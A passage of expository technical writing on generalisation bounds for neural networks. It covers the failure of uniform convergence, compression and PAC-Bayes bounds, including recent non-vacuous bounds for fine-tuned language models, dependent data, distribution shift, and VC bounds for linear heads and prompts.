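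Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels. The sum becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the rule is wrong on the entire altered sample. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered sample was as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence requires a collection of samples, with total probability at least 1 − δ, such that every rule learned from a sample in the collection has an observed error close to its true error on every sample in the collection. For δ ≤ 1/4, any collection this probable contains some sample together with its altered version. The rule learned from that sample has a true error near 0 but an observed error of 1 on the altered version. The gap between observed and true error is therefore still nearly 1, even if we keep only rules with tiny true error.

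Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although its error on fresh points was small and kept falling as the training sample grew.

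The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the observed error can be above or below the true error. It leaves open whether a one-sided bound could succeed, and whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation. The VC bound for consistent hypotheses is one-sided, since it only excludes hypotheses that have a large true error and make no mistakes on the sample. In the linear example, none of the rules that training typically reaches has a large true error.

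The VC bound is nevertheless vacuous for these rules. If we reverse the noise in some of the training inputs before training, the resulting rule is wrong on the original versions of exactly those inputs. With enough noise coordinates, this holds for every subset of the training inputs, so the reachable rules shatter the sample and d is at least m. The growth function counts all these patterns of mistakes, even though fresh examples almost never fall where the mistakes occur.

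### Counting bits instead of weights

Another reply keeps the large class but treats its members unequally. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that long-established bounds of this type already account for good performance after a perfect fit. Before seeing the data, we give each hypothesis h in a countable class a weight P(h), called its prior, so that the weights add up to at most 1. We then allow h a failure probability of δP(h) instead of an equal share. By the calculation for a single hypothesis, every consistent h satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

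er(h) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

One possible prior assigns probability 2^(−C) to a hypothesis whose description takes C bits, in a code that is fixed before seeing the data and in which no description is the beginning of another. The bound's numerator is then about 0.69C + ln(1/δ), which depends on the length of the description rather than directly on the number of weights. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound is below 1 if the network's description takes less than about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes. To guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent, the description must fit in about 900 bytes. Inception's weights take up 6.6 million bytes at 32 bits each, so they would have to be compressed by a factor of about 730 to bring the bound below 1.

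Unlike the VC bound, this bound can be lower for true labels than for random ones. Fifty thousand labels chosen at random from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that fits them all needs a description nearly that long. The bound is then about ln 10, or 2.3, which correctly guarantees nothing, since an error rate can't exceed 1. A network that fits the true labels may have a much shorter description, which would give a lower bound.

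PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a hypothesis drawn at random from a distribution that the learner chooses after seeing the data. The penalty depends on how far that distribution is from the prior. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used such a bound to obtain an error bound below 1 for a three-layer network on handwritten digits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that many later guarantees apply only to a compressed or randomised version of the network and may not hold for the original. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that this may be because compression removes the components that a network picks up from the noise in its particular sample.

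Recent work has produced informative bounds for much larger models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied a language model with four billion parameters, fine-tuned on tasks whose answers a program can check. They fine-tuned one copy in the usual way, then trained another to imitate it by adjusting only a small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The penalty in the bound counts only the bits needed to describe this update, because the prior may depend on anything fixed before the fine-tuning examples are drawn. The penalties they report for mathematics, programming and general knowledge correspond to updates of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte.

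With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the compressed model's measured accuracy. The compressed models were 84 to 97 per cent as accurate as the ordinary fine-tuned ones. They still make mistakes on their training tasks, so the penalty shrinks like 1/√m instead of 1/m.

Other results are less tight. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits of loss per token for GPT-2 Small, an older language model. The measured loss is 7.37 bits, and random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a guarantee of 8.78 per cent for an image network with 4.2 million weights, compared with 946.8 per cent from a PAC-Bayes bound based on the weights.

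That network's error on 10,000 test images was 0.82 per cent. From the test images alone, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its true error is at most about 1 per cent, because the network was fixed before anyone tested it. A held-out test set is therefore still better for certifying a single network's error, while bounds computed from the training data are more useful for explaining why the error is low.

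Wilson holds that a flexible class combined with a preference for compressible solutions explains the behaviour of large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the simplicity of an individual network depends on the code or parametrisation used to describe it, and that no theorem connects such simplicity to low error in general. The classical guarantee depends instead on the capacity of a whole class.

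The prior-weighted bound holds for any code fixed in advance, but under a different code the same network may have a long description, which makes the bound vacuous. The bound also does not explain why training on natural data finds networks that are short in a convenient code. Small weights are not a reliable substitute for a short description. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits with the smallest possible weights and got an error of 1.2 per cent. When they preprocessed the images, the norm of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, but the error halved.

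### Dependent examples and changing distributions

All these guarantees require independently drawn examples. If a data set contains ten crops of each of 5,000 photographs, only the photographs are independent draws, so m is 5,000, not 50,000.

In text, neighbouring words depend on one another, so the independent examples are at best whole documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. They therefore bound the average loss when each token is redrawn after the same preceding text, which doesn't require independent tokens. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, they estimate that this loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training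 loss is about 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. The guarantee covers new continuations of the training texts, but not new documents.

New cases may also come from a distribution other than P. If no kind of case is more than c times as common among them as under P, the error grows by at most a factor of c. For example, the 1.2 per cent guarantee for rectangles becomes 12 per cent when c = 10. If the new cases have zero probability under P, the hypothesis can be wrong on all of them.

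A guarantee can also fail when the new cases depend on the training data, even if their distribution looks unchanged. In the linear example, the altered sample has exactly the same distribution as a fresh one, but the learned rule misclassifies every example in it. An adversary who knows the learned rule can choose cases in this way. Reusing a test set to select among many models creates a milder dependence between the chosen model and the test examples.

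Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantees fail when the deployed model is used on a different kind of task, unless labelled examples of the new kind are available. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, it counts as a single fixed hypothesis, so the bound needs no penalty for its description. With 1,000 such examples and 95 per cent confidence, the model's true accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points below its observed accuracy.

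### Small classes built on large networks

The VC bound can still be useful for a large network if the learner adjusts only a small part of it. Suppose a network trained on other data turns each image into 512 numbers, and the learner fits a half-space to these numbers for a yes/no task. These half-spaces have VC dimension 513, however many weights the network has. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, any consistent half-space has an error of at most 18.6 per cent. If the learner uses a support vector machine, the stable-compression bound lowers this to 2.9 per cent.

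Choosing a prompt for a fixed language model is a similar case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20 prompts of 20 tokens, but the natural logarithm of this number is only about 216. By the finite-class bound, a prompt that makes no mistakes on 5,000 examples has an error of at most 4.4 per cent with the same confidence. With 100 examples, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this shortage with priors that favour more plausible prompts.

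For whole networks, the worst-case sample size depends on the architecture through the VC dimension. At a fixed accuracy and confidence, order WL log W examples are enough for any ReLU network with W weights and L layers that fits the sample, so doubling the number of layers without adding weights roughly doubles this number. Yang and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for transformers, with the input length inside the logarithm.

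For the 8-layer network that shatters 10 million points, the lower bound of Devroye and Lugosi implies that any learner needs at least about 83 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence on every distribution. Networks of similar size learn from far fewer images, so a guarantee that explains their success has to use some property of the data or of the network that training finds.
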